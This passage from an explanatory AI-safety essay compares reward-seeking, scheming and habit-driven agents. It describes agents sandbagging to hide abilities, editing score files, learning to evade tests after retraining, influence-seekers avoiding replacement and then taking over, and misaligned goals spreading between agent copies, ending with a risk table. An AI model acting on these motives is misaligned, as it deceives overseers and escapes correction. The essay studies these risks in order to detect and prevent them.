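Carlsmith also expects reward-seekers to be more open than schemers about what they can do. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can break into a computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. The developer can easily check the result and reward success, so a reward-seeker will do its best, but a schemer might fail on purpose to hide its abilities. In AI safety research, a reward-seeker might do poor work that looks good, while a schemer might deliberately sabotage the research.

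These are good reasons to prefer a reward-seeker to a schemer, but they don't show that it is safer than an agent with learned habits. An agent that habitually hardcodes doesn't prepare takeovers or conceal its abilities either. Deciding which account implies more dangerous agents requires comparing an agent that responds to incentives, and can do something entirely new because of them, with one that does neither.

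### Honest tests

In an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model reward for misbehaving and see whether it accepts. In Redwood Research's version, they give the model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container. They explain the arrangement truthfully, including that they may not release the model if it misbehaves. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum anyway.

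For the duration converter, a developer might let the agent edit the file that holds its score and promise to use whatever number it writes as its actual reward. An agent whose goal is working code has no reason to edit the file. A reward-seeker should write in the highest number allowed and might not fix the bug. An agent with a habit of hardcoding would probably hardcode "1h30m" and "2h05m", unless it also had a habit of editing score files.

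The agent may not believe the offer, because developers often deceive models in other tests. A reward-seeker might suspect that they will interrupt and penalise it as soon as it touches the file. A record of honesty with models would help, but Redwood Research isn't confident it would be enough. An agent might also edit the file because it reads the offer as an instruction, much as the o3 checkpoint might have treated a hint about even numbers as part of a puzzle.

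Developers have other ways to expose a reward-seeker besides honest tests. They can reserve some high-quality checks for evaluation only, study models they have deliberately trained to seek reward, and monitor models in ordinary use for attempts to seize control of the reward system. Redwood Research thinks this evidence would probably reveal some kind of misalignment before a reward-seeker became dangerous, though not necessarily which kind.

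An influence-seeker should refuse the offer, because accepting could lead developers to replace it. A schemer has a similar reason to refuse, and might not want anything the developers could put in a container anyway. A model that passes an honest test might therefore be well-behaved, distrustful or patient.

### What training against the warning signs leaves behind

Developers who catch a reward-seeker will be tempted to penalise the behaviour and carry on. Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient. If Magma punishes every attempt to seize control that it discovers, Alex's best remaining strategy for getting reward is to avoid attempts that people could discover in time to punish. A quick and decisive takeover would still earn high reward, because nobody could lower the score afterwards.

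To separate the effects of testing from those of training, suppose a company trains 100 models, of which 60 are obvious reward-seekers, 10 are influence-seekers or schemers, and 30 are well-behaved. All 60 reward-seekers fail an honest test and the rest pass. If the company discards the models that failed, the share that is misaligned falls from 70% to 25% (10 of 40). This is a large improvement, but the remaining misaligned models are all hard to detect.

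Now suppose the company retrains the 60 failures until they pass. Half become well-behaved and half merely learn to distrust the test. All 100 models now pass, so the company can no longer use the test to identify the misaligned ones. There are 40 of those, four times as many as went undetected before.

In principle, developers can easily avoid this outcome if they don't train on a test or keep adjusting the training until the model passes it. But if every new model fails, they have to release one that they know is misaligned, train against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors. Redwood Research calls this a triple bind and expects some companies to take the risk even after noticing the problem.

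This kind of selection naturally produces influence-seekers, because they do whatever keeps developers from replacing them. At first they care about influence in the near future, not over decades, so they aren't schemers. Redwood Research argues that this might change after release, because a released influence-seeker already has most of the near-term influence it can get, and even a slight interest in the distant future could then determine what it does next. Once it was able to take over, it would have good reason to do so, because nobody could replace it afterward.

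Some methods of preventing reward-seeking carry their own risks. Inoculation prompting might leave a model without a general desire to game, but it works by letting the model game its training while its other motives stay intact. A schemer does the same thing for its own reasons, and Mallen worries that inoculation prompting could make this strategy more obvious to the model.

Mallen and a colleague have therefore proposed giving a model a "spillway motivation", a deliberately harmless form of reward-seeking. They hope that any gaming the model learns in training would then come from this motive instead of a worse one. Ideally the motive would be easy to satisfy, stable when the model thinks about it and responsive only to the developer. The drawback is that the model might game more often, and with a more coherent goal than it would otherwise have.

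Training away hardcoding can also leave subtler habits, such as special cases that a reviewer is less likely to spot. The update rule reinforces these on either account. But a reward-seeker can work out what developers will catch next without the further training that a habit needs to become subtler.

### Motives that change during use

An agent that is safe at release may not stay safe. Redwood Research argues that reward-seeking is especially unstable, partly because an agent may reconsider what it wants if it discovers that nobody is scoring its work. Ordinary pressures could also change an agent's aims. For example, an agent that hides a shortcut in a scheduling system may later have to hide evidence of that deception, and so have more and more to lose from an honest review.

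Another danger is that a new aim might spread between copies. Agents increasingly share notes, code and message channels. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit others to it that an agent seeking only a high score on its current task lacks. Mallen cites the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X as an example of a character trait spreading this way.

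Companies run so many agent sessions that even a very rare change could matter. If one session in a million developed an ambitious goal, a company that ran five million sessions would have a 99% chance of at least one. The number of agents affected would then depend on how many others each one converts. If each converts an average of 0.5 others, the expected total is only two, counting the original. If each converts an average of 1.5, the tenth round alone would be expected to add about 58. Limits on communication between agents are useful because they can reduce how many others each agent converts, even if they never stop the original change.

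Mallen considers this spread the most plausible way for a company's internal agents to cause a catastrophe directly, although no such catastrophe seems likely at present. Agents with learned habits could also absorb a harmful idea from shared notes, and Mallen doesn't claim that the problem is unique to fitness-seekers. But if their habits give them no general aim to reconsider, the first change has one fewer way to happen.

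Because reward-seekers are easy to satisfy, they are also open to offers of later reward, whether from outsiders or from one ambitious agent among them. An agent acting from habit wouldn't respond to such an offer, though an outsider who knew the habit's cue could trigger it on purpose.

Training agents on their everyday work would give reward-seekers a clear idea of what to pursue and make their motives less likely to drift. But it would also teach them which kinds of misconduct people fail to notice. If developers based the reward on how well an entire deployment went, copies of an agent that used to compete might begin to cooperate.

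### How soon the difference could matter

Reward-seekers are safer than schemers mainly because people have time to notice them and respond. Some experts think that time may be short. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a November 2026 lecture in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. He said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning AI systems that pursue their own goals and that no one, not even a president, could stop. He put the chance at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

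In an interview the following week (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano estimated that the risk of takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current method has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

These are one expert's judgements, and they don't show that today's models seek reward, but they matter for the choice of remedy. Better graders reduce test gaming on either account, so a company could see years of steady improvement without learning which kind of agent it has. If a new model then became far more capable within months, the company would have little time to find out.

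Reward-seeking looks more dangerous in far superhuman agents. An agent guided by learned heuristics would need particular drives to attempt and carry out a takeover, while a reward-seeker would need only the ability and a source of reward that still operates. For agents that do AI research, the two types are closer in danger. Reward-seekers are more likely to hide flaws in their work and to change their aims, but they also respond to better incentives and will inform on one another. The table assumes that agents remain the same type as they become more capable, which they may not.

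| Agents | Account | Likely harm | Warning signs | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's agents | Learned heuristics | Hardcoded answers, skipped checks and false reports, mostly on work that resembles training | The same trick continues after the agent learns that it no longer scores | Repair flawed training tasks; retrain the habit; run hidden tests |
| Today's agents | Reward-seeking | Similar shortcuts, plus deliberate efforts to fool the grader | Behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader | Improve graders and review; describe rewards honestly |
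| Agents doing AI research | Learned heuristics | Poor work where training gave little feedback; rare but serious accidents | Open, uneven failures in broad testing | Train and test on more kinds of work; restrict permissions |
| Agents doing AI research | Reward-seeking | Research that looks better than it is; attempts to control rewards; ambitious aims that spread between copies | Failed honest tests; attempts to edit scores; misconduct that vanishes suddenly after retraining | Use copies as monitors; assign smaller tasks; limit communication; try deals; audit during use |
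| Far superhuman agents | Learned heuristics | Uncertain: from isolated accidents to loss of control through drives for resources or access | Agents steadily gather permissions and computing power | Find and remove such drives while people can still check the agents |
| Far superhuman agents | Reward-seeking | Takeover to secure reward | Perhaps none, if earlier training removed the visible cases | Avoid building such agents; deals may only delay the danger |
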